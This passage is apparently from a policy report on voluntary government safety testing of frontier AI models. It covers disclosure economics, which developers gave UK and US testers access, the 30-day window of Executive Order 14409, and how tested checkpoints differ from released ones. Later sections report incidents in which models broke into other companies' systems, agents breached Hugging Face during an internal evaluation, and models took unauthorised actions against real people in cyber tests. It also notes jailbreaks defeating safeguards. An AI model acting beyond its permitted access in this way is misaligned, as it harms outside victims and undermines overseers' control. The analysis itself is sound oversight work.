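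A laboratory experiment can measure scepticism more directly because the experimenter controls what each person knows. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a game in which a sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The sender cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number, and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. If unravelling were complete, every sender with a number above 1 would show it.

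In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The researchers also asked participants what they expected the other side to do. Senders' expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Their silence was therefore a reasonable response to credulous receivers and cannot be explained by confusion about the game.

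The need for feedback is a problem for AI, because outsiders rarely find out what an untested model could have done. Professional investors may be more sceptical than participants in a laboratory game, but they also need cases to learn from.

### Does the public know who declined?

NIST's count of evaluations does not show which developers refused a test, and people cannot draw conclusions from refusals they don't know about. If a model has no announced result, it may have passed, the testers may have found a problem, the developer may have refused a test, or the testers may never have asked for one. CAISI's small budget makes the last explanation plausible.

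An invitation to be tested can play the same role as evidence does in Dye's model. If the testers privately invited a random half of developers, invited developers below 0.41 could refuse and pass for uninvited ones. The testers could prevent this by publishing their invitations and the replies, which requires no power to compel testing. However, they depend on developers' goodwill, and embarrassing developers publicly could damage it.

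The audience also has to believe that the developer knows roughly how its model would do. That is a reasonable assumption about a leading developer that tests its own models extensively. It is less reasonable about a small company, or when only government specialists with classified knowledge can assess the hazard. A developer that declines such a test may not know what the testers would find.

Customers may not know which tests to ask about either. Grossman noted in a footnote that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer has no idea what to ask, and that a disclosure law appeared to have benefits in such a case. The ways in which an AI model might be dangerous are similarly open-ended, and customers will not infer anything from a developer's silence about a danger they have not thought of.

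### Are the results verifiable, and is bad news bad for everyone?

A government body can confirm that it tested a model, which makes a false claim of testing risky. Outsiders can less easily check whether a developer has published everything relevant, including the version tested and the limits on the testers' access. Milgrom analysed a related case in which a buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts. A salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a safety report that presents selected results can reasonably make the same assumption, but they need to know how many results there were in total.

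A safe developer would also have less reason to take a test that can miss problems, because a clean result would benefit it less than one from a conclusive test, while the burden of testing would be the same.

Unravelling also assumes that everyone agrees which results are unfavourable. Every buyer of apples wants more of them, but a finding that a model can break into computer networks would worry a regulator and might attract an investor, or a security company that wants to use the model for defence. A developer might therefore decline a test because it expects the model to look weak. An observer who assumed that every refusal concealed a danger would then wrongly infer that the model was dangerously capable.

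### Do customers and investors punish refusal?

Even a customer who correctly infers that a model is dangerous may keep using it. The fat in a salad dressing mainly affects the person who eats it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon may have no connection to the developer's customers. A business choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay much to reduce the risk to strangers.

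If, in the cost example, customers pay only a fraction *w* of the value of safety, developers below 2*c*/*w* stay silent. With *c* = 0.1, that is a fifth of developers when *w* is 1 and four fifths when *w* is one quarter. If *w* is below one fifth, nobody takes the test, even though every customer draws the right inference from silence. Investors might give safety more weight if they feared lawsuits or regulation. A government could increase the penalty for refusal by buying only models whose developers had accepted a test.

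Grossman proposed warranties for cases where sellers cannot cheaply prove quality. A buyer with a full warranty need not worry about quality, and a rational buyer treats a partial warranty as a sign of a poor product. An AI developer could promise to compensate its customers if the model harmed them. That promise would leave out most victims of the gravest harms unless it also covered third parties. The damage could also exceed what the company could pay.

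### What do confidentiality and delay cost?

Testing can be a substantial burden for a developer. Staff must provide access and explain the model, and the company may worry that details of an unreleased product will leak. If the release has to wait, a competitor may reach customers first. The period of early government access under Executive Order 14409 could add to the delay, though a developer that uses those days for its own testing may lose little time.

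Testing is also a greater burden for some developers than for others. A large company can assign a team to work with the testers, while a small one may have to take engineers away from its product. A refusal from the small company would then be weaker evidence that its model is dangerous. In general, a refusal is most informative when the developer probably knows how its model would do, could easily take the test, and has no other obvious reason to decline.

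### When a duty to publish discourages testing

Requiring sellers to publish test results can backfire if testing remains optional, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). Their argument concerns sellers who do not know their product's quality until they test it, and buyers who cannot see whether a seller has tested.

Suppose quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a test costs 0.05. If sellers have no duty to publish their results, some sellers will test. If nobody tested, buyers would pay 0.5 for every product, and a seller could test in secret, publish a result above 0.5 and otherwise pretend not to have tested. This would raise its expected price by 0.125, more than the test costs. Buyers know this, so they become suspicious of anyone who claims not to have tested. In the end every seller tests and publishes.

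Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish the result of any test, and they obey. A silent seller must then be untested, so buyers pay 0.5 for its product. A seller that tests must publish bad results as well as good ones, so it also receives 0.5 on average, but it has spent 0.05 on the test. Sellers therefore don't test, and each ends up with 0.5 instead of the earlier 0.45, so an industry might well support such a rule.

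A law that requires AI developers to publish what they find about dangerous capabilities, but lets them decide whether to look, could discourage them from looking. This effect would probably be strongest for hazards that developers know little about before testing, and weaker where they need the results for other purposes, such as improving the product. If a developer already has a good idea of the result, agreeing to a test whose results it must publish is a favourable sign. Declining then looks unfavourable, so unravelling can start again from the decision to test.

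Government testing differs from the secret tests in this argument because the government knows that the test took place. But a developer can currently learn of a problem from the testers without necessarily making it public. A duty to publish every government finding would remove that advantage and could discourage developers from volunteering if they are unsure how their models will do. Making testing compulsory as well would avoid this, because developers could no longer escape publication by declining.

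If testing stays voluntary, the government might get more participation by publishing less detail. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) compares a certifier that maximises its profit with a regulator that wants the market to learn as much as possible. The profit-maximising certifier leaves some sellers uninformed, as in Dye's model, so disclosure is only partial. The regulator prefers a less precise measure of quality, because more sellers then seek certification and disclosure unravels. A government tester has different aims from a commercial certifier, but it could similarly publish a broad grade and give the full findings only to the developer. The public would learn less about each tested model, so this is worthwhile only if it attracts enough developers that would otherwise have declined.

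## Which developers and models have governments been able to test?

By June 2026, five of the six major American developers had agreed to let the US government test models before release. In Britain two years earlier, press reports named only one company that had given testers that kind of access. Participation has clearly grown, but the public record shows which developers signed agreements much more often than it shows which models they then handed over. Several of the known gaps became public only because journalists or members of parliament asked.

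### Early access in Britain

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving UK AISI early access to their latest models, according to *Safety first?*, an assessment of model testing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Sunak said Meta had also agreed to cooperate. The parties published no detailed terms, so outsiders could not tell which models the promise covered or how early the testers were supposed to get them.

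By April 2024 the arrangement seemed to be faltering. Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had given UK AISI access for testing. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without prior testing by the institute. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had provided pre-release access. The newsletter described Claude 3 as the most powerful language model then available to the public, which would presumably have made it the one the institute most wanted to test.

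The companies gave practical reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through a separate procedure in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. These explanations are plausible for a programme only a few months old, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might have given similar ones.

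On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in Parliament whether the institute had had access to the models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had changed their models when asked (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). His committee published its report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test unreleased models, and wrote that "if true" this would undermine the institute's mission. The committee was therefore responding to reports of refused access that it had not confirmed itself.

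The science committee asked the government to say which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them, what it had found and whether developers had made changes as a result. The committee also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman*. Publishing those names would have told the public who had refused, which arguments about unravelling assume people already know.

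UK AISI gave a more positive account that spring. It had tested one frontier model before deployment and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies. This is consistent with Politico's account that one developer had cooperated and others were still negotiating. Access improved later in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so neither company's absence in the spring was a lasting refusal.

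### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next public dispute concerned Google, the first company to cooperate. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. When Fortune (2025) asked whether Google had submitted the model to UK AISI or its American counterpart, Google gave a statement that did not address the question. Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge of public transparency.

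In July 2025, the British government was asked in Parliament whether Google had kept those commitments. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was continuing discussions with all the major developers.

On 29 August 2025, a cross-party group of British parliamentarians published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories, while PauseAI, the activist group that organised the letter, lists 63 in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories argued that releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI, but only after the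 release on 25 March.

The critics complained that Google had not told the public who tested the model, which concerned the transparency promised at Seoul. They also complained that UK AISI had received the model too late, which concerned the pre-release testing announced at Bletchley. Google answered the first complaint and confirmed the second in its reply to TIME, five months after the release. A test after release can still lead a developer to fix a fault, but it cannot inform the decision to release.

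The case also shows a difficulty in measuring participation. A register that recorded only whether testers ever received a model would list Gemini 2.5 Pro as submitted. A useful register would also need the dates of submission and release.

### The American agreements and Meta's absence

Seven weeks after Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to government review, according to a New York Times report relayed in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The New York Times also reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta by email to agree, though neither Meta nor the government had officially disclosed those exchanges. When the May agreements were signed, Tom's Hardware reported that every major American frontier laboratory now took part, and The Next Web described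 a system covering all five major laboratories, but both counts left out Meta.

Coverage of the major developers was thus either complete or five out of six, depending on which companies counted as major. Both counts leave out Amazon, which builds its own models, and every developer outside the United States.

Meta's spokesman Francis Brennan said that the company shared the administration's aims and hoped to sign the agreement soon (Hale, 2026). The delay still fits poorly with Meta's earlier explanation for its absence from British testing. In 2024 Clegg had cited the company's relationship with the American institute, but two years later Meta was the only major company without an American agreement.

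In August 2026 the White House invited Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss the voluntary cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). These tests are separate from CAISI's agreements, so attending the meeting would not have made Meta a party to a CAISI agreement. It is unclear whether Meta has since signed one.

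Meta continued to release models in the meantime. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) describes the model card for Muse Wonder, which came out on 12 October. Meta could not rule out that the model reached the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. The article mentions no government tester, but a news summary could easily have omitted one.

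An outside test would be most useful for this kind of model, because the company's conclusion depends on its safeguards and its own assessment did not determine whether the model had the underlying capability. The cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 would not necessarily cover such a model.

Meta does use outside testers. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the private security firm tested Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, on multi-stage attack scenarios and smaller tasks in areas such as network security. So someone outside Meta examined the model, even without a government test. But Irregular did the work as part of a new collaboration with Meta, and its published account is about hacking, so it doesn't show what government specialists in biological or chemical weapons would have found.

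The table shows the record by developer. "Not stated" means that the public accounts contain no information, though a test may still have taken place.

| Developer | Pre-release access for UK AISI | Agreement with CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | None for Claude 3 (March 2024); given for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year | 2024, since renegotiated |
| OpenAI | None reported by April 2024; given for o1 later that year | 2024, since renegotiated |
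| Google DeepMind | Given by April 2024; Gemini 2.5 Pro shared only after release (March 2025) | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Testing agreement announced in May 2026 | May 2026 |
| xAI | Not stated | May 2026 |
| Meta | None reported by April 2024 | Not signed by late June 2026; later position unclear |
| DeepSeek (China) | Not stated; testers need no consent once it publishes a model's weights | Not stated; testers need no consent once it publishes a model's weights |

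Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* mentions Microsoft's British agreement, which came at the same time as its American one. An agreement makes testing possible, but it does not show that the developer submitted a particular release, that the testers had time to examine it, or that anyone published the result. The last column is therefore not a list of tested models. Evidence on those points has to come from the developer's safety documents or a report by the testers.

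### What does the count of 40 evaluations measure?

NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations, as of 5 May 2026, is the main public measure of how much testing CAISI has done. It shows that CAISI has tested models as well as signed agreements, but it is unclear what counts as one evaluation. In NIST's announcement, the total follows a sentence about evaluations before release, assessments after release and "other research", so it is not a count of pre-deployment tests. One model could also be counted several times if testers examined it for different hazards or tested a later version.

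NIST gave no breakdown by developer either. The Next Web wrote that the evaluations took place under agreements with only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that models from Google, Microsoft and xAI had not undergone American pre-release review before May. If all 40 evaluations involved OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI completed about two a month across both companies, which would suggest that it tested the same models repeatedly or tested minor versions, rather than 40 separate flagship products. But the total could include models that CAISI obtained without an agreement.

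The published total of 40 evaluations could reflect very different levels of coverage, depending on how many models were tested. Suppose that developers built 50 models worth testing in the period. If each evaluation covered a different model, the testers saw 80% of them. If the testers ran four evaluations on each model, one for each of four hazards, they saw 10 models, or 20%. Even if the tests were perfect and found nothing dangerous, up to 20% of the 50 models could be dangerous in the first case and up to 80% in the second, because any of the untested models could be dangerous.

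Later totals may be even harder to interpret, because the government now has two channels for testing. In August the White House did not say how the government would report the results of the voluntary cyber tests or whether it would make any of them public. OpenAI asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's specialists the central role in those tests. If the security agencies run them separately, CAISI's total might leave out some of the most important tests of cyber capability.

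### Models that governments can test without consent

A developer's consent matters most when only the developer has the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. A government can then test them without an agreement, as CAISI has done with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

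In some respects, downloading an open-weight model gives testers better access than an agreement does. They can run the model on their own machines, including in a classified setting, without the developer seeing their questions. They can retrain it to remove its refusals, as someone determined to misuse it might. They can keep the file and repeat the test a year later with better methods, and the developer cannot withdraw it. They also know that they have the same version other people downloaded, which they may not be sure of when a developer supplies a model under an agreement.

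Governments that test published weights do so after release. If a test shows that the model can help with a biological weapon, nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The government can warn people and prepare defences, but it is too late to persuade the developer to delay release. Testers also lack the developer's explanation of how it trained the model and what its own tests found. The developer may also run a modified version in its own app, so the results may not apply there.

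Governments can learn a good deal about a closed model after release, without special access, by using it as a customer would. UK AISI did this in April 2024, when it tested publicly available language models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of their safeguards. In some areas the models could provide knowledge useful for causing harm, and even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) defeated their safeguards. But the safeguards stay on during this kind of testing, which makes the underlying capabilities harder to measure, and the developer can see the queries and close the account.

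Open weights do not remove selection altogether, because developers choose which weights to publish. Meta has published the weights of a small model with about 30 billion parameters but kept its flagship closed, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). When Meta released Muse Wonder, it had not said whether it would publish that model's weights. A government could therefore test the small model thoroughly without asking anyone, but it would depend on Meta for equivalent access to the flagship, the model most likely to be dangerous.

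The testers' own priorities can also skew which models get tested. NIST says one aim of its agreements is a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", which gives CAISI a reason to examine prominent Chinese models. Smaller developers of open-weight models may attract less interest. If their models go untested, it will be because no tester chose to examine them, so readers can't infer anything about what the developers expected a test to find.

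### Which way has selection run?

Among American developers, CAISI's testing has probably favoured the more capable models since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, its first two partners, were among the leaders throughout. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web. Meta, the last major company without an agreement, was behind at that point. Constantin reported that, by Meta's own figures, the first Muse Spark came fourth on one index of capability, scoring 52 against the leaders' 57.

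This pattern is far from the worst case, in which only weaker developers volunteer, but it has large exceptions. Google was also a leading developer, and its models had no American pre-release review before May 2026, if The Next Web is right. The British record from 2024 looks worse, since UK AISI did not test Claude 3 before its release, even though the model was at or near the top of the field. A year later, the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro late, although Google had been its most cooperative partner. Coverage of the most capable models was unreliable when the programmes were new but has improved over time.

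Meta claims that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. It is unclear whether Meta still lacks a testing agreement. If it does, and if its claim is accurate, the main known gap in American coverage has grown since the spring to include a frontier model.

Capability is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Meta had a similar incident, in which a model in testing breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Such breaches therefore occurred both at companies with CAISI agreements and at Meta, which had been resisting one. Three companies are too few to compare rates, but the incidents don't support the idea that developers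 who sign are the safe ones, or that Meta's absence was harmless because its models ranked lower.

The disputes over access also contain no evidence that a developer withheld a model because it expected a bad result. The reasons on record are practical difficulty, duplication between countries and unfinished negotiations. This offers limited reassurance, because a developer that withheld a model to avoid a bad result would be unlikely to say so.

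The record is weakest on which of its models each developer has submitted. Readers can't tell from NIST's announcement whether OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted every major model since 2024 or only some of them.

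## Which version is tested, when, and for how long?

Even when a developer submits a model, the testers might examine a different version from the one customers later use. A result applies only to the version tested, under the conditions and at the time of the test.

### How the tested version can differ from the released one

A test is more severe if it is more likely to reveal a dangerous capability. A clean result from a severe test is reassuring about a product that is harder to misuse than the version tested, but a clean result from a mild test gives little assurance about a product that is easier to misuse.

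Removing safeguards makes a capability test more rigorous. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists ways for a developer to do this. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or let testers switch off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Testers who have only the commercial product also face usage limits, which may prevent them from running enough queries for reliable statistics.

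Several products can also share one model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, but Anthropic designed Fable for the general public and lifted some safeguards for Mythos, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Testing the shared model without safeguards would be informative about both products, but a test of Fable with its safeguards on would not show what a customer could do with Mythos.

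Many other differences can make a model less capable in a test than in real use. Testers may have a weaker scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and work through a task in steps) than users do. Charnock and colleagues note that changing the scaffold alone can change performance significantly. A restrictive system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message, can also make a model fail at something it is able to do.

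Results also depend on how many tokens (short pieces of text) evaluators let a model use on a task. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AISI capped its standard cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that the cap understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks with the cap, and at all six without it. An attacker willing to pay for more computing could therefore get more from a model than a capped test would suggest.

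| Difference between the test and real use | Likely effect on a test for dangerous capability |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards are off in the test | More severe |
| The test uses a restrictive system prompt that the product lacks | Less severe |
| Testers have weaker tools or a smaller token budget | Less severe |
| Testers have an earlier checkpoint | Usually less severe, because later training tends to add ability |
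| Simulated targets have no defenders | More severe; success may overstate what the model could do to a defended target |
| The developer changes the model after the test | Unknown until someone tests it again |

Several of these differences can apply to the same test. A test without safeguards may still be too mild overall if the testers had an early checkpoint and a small budget, so a reader needs to know the whole configuration to judge a clean result.

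### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, show how much a result can change between checkpoints. The institute had built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

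AISI then received a newer checkpoint, and reported in May that this version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also become the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible rates after *k* successes in *n* attempts. With *q* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

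[*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3 successes in 10, this interval runs from 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10, from 31% to 83%. Combining the two intervals gives a range for the difference between the versions, from 12 percentage points in favour of the older one to 60 points in favour of the newer one. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, chance would split those at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30% and 60%.

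The Cooling Tower result strengthens the case that the newer checkpoint really was better, but it isn't conclusive. If the two versions were equally capable, a combined gap at least as large as the one across both simulations would arise by chance about 7% of the time, assuming the first version also made ten attempts at Cooling Tower and failed them all.

Both explanations of the gap are a problem for anyone relying on a single test. Either the improvement is real and the April result was out of date within weeks, or it is luck and ten attempts can produce scores of 30% and 60% for equally capable models.

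The imprecision matters most when every attempt fails, since even one success shows that the ability exists. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% per attempt, at 95% confidence, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Some features of the test made success easier than it would be in practice. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. The assurance for customers is also limited because neither report identifies which checkpoint Anthropic's early users had.

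### How long do evaluators get?

External evaluators usually get days rather than weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Earlier that year, evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out commitments for the developers that sign it, at least 20 business days (four working weeks) is appropriate for most model evaluations.

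Evaluators have complained since the early tests that testing periods are too short. Charnock and colleagues cite a UK AISI publication from 2024, the year of the joint British and American tests, to support the view that more time would allow clearer conclusions. They see some improvement since then, including longer periods in some recent evaluations, but describe access as inconsistent.

Evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks, try standard prompting methods and find obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong, so they may miss capabilities that can only be detected with this extra work. Because a short test is likely to miss more than a longer one, a clean result from it should count as weaker evidence that a capability is absent.

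Evaluators with enough computing can run 42 attempts in parallel, so the precision of a success rate need not depend much on how long they have. But people need days to work out why an agent got stuck and whether a better tool would have helped. In the first Mythos Preview evaluation, the model failed at the Cooling Tower simulation because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. The institute warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, the skill the simulation was meant to measure. The testers could have checked by starting the model past those sections, but preparing such a variation takes staff time.

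A longer test burdens the developer, which must supply staff to support it and may have to delay the release. Charnock and colleagues assume in their comparison that the number of evaluators stays the same. A developer could reasonably ask a government to send more evaluators instead of testing for longer, though CAISI's small budget limits how many it could send.

### What the 30-day window allows

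Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum period for government access but no minimum. As published in the Federal Register, the order describes access for "up to 30 days" before developers plan to release a covered model to "other trusted partners". A developer that handed over its model two days before the planned release would still meet the order's terms.

The developer also sets the release date, from which the 30 days are counted back. If it brings the release forward to match a competitor, the testers lose time. The order does not specify whether they would get more time if the release were delayed. It also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a particular model is covered, so a developer that asked late could use up part of the window waiting for an answer.

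Developers may release a model to trusted partners well before they release it to the public. GPT-5.6 is an example, although its release came before the government had finished the framework. OpenAI gave a small group of partners a preview on 26 June 2026, and the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which cites Axios. A government that received such a model 30 days before the partners would have had it for at least 42 days before the public did. It could repeat tests after the partner release, but some outsiders would already be using the model, and the order makes no provision for testing changes the developer makes in response to their experience.

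The American order describes access of up to 30 calendar days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays. That is about the minimum considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European code. If CAISI or the NSA took 20 working days to test a model, at most two would remain for the developer to fix a problem and the testers to check the fix.

An earlier draft, which President Trump declined to sign on 21 May, would have allowed 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and reported that some industry officials had wanted 14 days. BGR describes the 90-day period as voluntary, while The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls it mandatory. They may be describing different drafts, since according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early, unsigned draft would have been mandatory.

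A longer testing window can be worse. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the shorter period because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. A developer facing a 90-day window would have to hand over an early checkpoint, which would make the result less accurate, or hold back a finished model while competitors released theirs, which would make the developer less willing to take part.

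*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published the finished framework by 13 October, but the press has reported some of its terms. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints. This should narrow the gap between the tested version and the released one, but leave less time to act on the result.

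### What happens before the window opens?

A 30-day window that counts back from a release misses whatever happens earlier, and it never begins if the developer doesn't plan to release the model. Developers can use unreleased models to write code or help with research. They also run their own tests, in which a model may act as an agent with access to computer systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never deploys it in a product for outsiders.

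The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened at this stage. It took place on 11–13 July 2026 during an internal evaluation, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The evaluation involved an unreleased model. Nolan relays an account of a conference talk in which OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to early May, about two months before the breach.

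A 30-day window would have covered little of this period. It would have included the first day of the breach only if OpenAI had planned to give the model to partners by 10 August, and the events of early May only if OpenAI had planned a release for early June. The breach is not evidence that the government's framework failed, because the government had not yet finished it.

Even a test at the right time might have missed the problem, because government evaluators would have examined the model on their own tasks, whereas the harm arose from a large group of agents in a company's own evaluation. An assessment of how OpenAI ran and monitored its evaluations would have been more relevant. Such an assessment is closer to the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose than to a test of a model.

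Government testing can also cause incidents. UK AISI disclosed that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations in July 2026, Nolan reports. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute said the actions stemmed from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Severe tests of early models therefore need strong containment, whether the developer or a government runs them.

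The new framework may restrict internal use for a short time. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and officials would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff would have limited use of its model during the evaluation. If that is right, the restriction would also discourage last-minute changes, so the released version would be more likely to match the tested one. But developers could no longer use those days freely for their own testing, and the restriction still wouldn't limit internal use in the months before the review.

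The abandoned draft might have given the government earlier notice. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported that the draft would ask developers to keep the government updated on upcoming models. The signed order leaves it to developers to contact the government first, so officials may not learn of a model if its developer doesn't contact them.

### Early tests, late tests and repeated tests

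Developers can reply that early versions change too fast to be worth testing. A government might spend a month testing a checkpoint, with the developer's staff supporting the work, and learn about a model that no longer exists. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, warning that changes in the 20 business days before release may leave the evaluators' version too different from the final one. The Mythos Preview results are an example of such a change, if the improvement was real.

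The reply is persuasive when a test result is meant to describe the released product, but much weaker for internal use, where the early checkpoint is the version in use. If that checkpoint can already carry out a network attack, the developer needs to know before giving it access to company systems, even if the next checkpoint will be different. An early warning also leaves time to design safeguards, which a test in the last week before launch does not.

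Evaluators can avoid having to choose one moment by testing more than once. They could do the slow work of building tasks and finding suitable tools on an early checkpoint, then run the same tests on the version the developer intends to release. The second round should take less time because the methods already exist. If the scores changed a lot, the testers would know where to look more closely, provided they had run enough attempts to distinguish a real change from chance.

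Testing would also have to continue after release. Brundage and colleagues say that existing outside assessments are one-off snapshots and that companies often update their systems without giving assessors access to check the new risks. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Major updates and serious incidents would trigger a new review, with automated monitoring between reviews.

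A test at launch cannot detect dangerous capabilities added by later updates, and even a small risk per update adds up. Suppose a developer updates a model every month and each update has an independent 5% chance of adding a dangerous capability. After a year, the chance that at least one update has done so is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

A full evaluation of every update would be impractical, and tests for some hazards are slow to repeat. Automated cyber tasks are fairly easy to run again, but a study of whether a model helps people with laboratory work needs new participants and specialist supervision. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the size of the change. Evaluators might only need to query a model after a minor update, while a large jump in capability could justify access to its internal workings.

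Someone must then decide which updates are minor, and the developer usually has the most information. A model's name is a poor guide, since both versions in the British tests were called Claude Mythos Preview. Testers could run a short automated test on each update and a fuller evaluation if the score exceeds a set threshold, but they would still need the developer to supply every new version.

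## Who must act on a dangerous finding, and who must be told?

An accurate test of the right version reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. If CAISI found that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, none of the main American documents on voluntary testing would legally require the developer to withhold the model or require anyone to warn the public.

### What the documents require

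Executive Order 14409 comes closest to a formal process, though only for cyber capabilities. Section 3(c), as printed in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The order does not require a developer to fix or delay a model that the NSA designates as covered. It does not change agencies' powers under other laws, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

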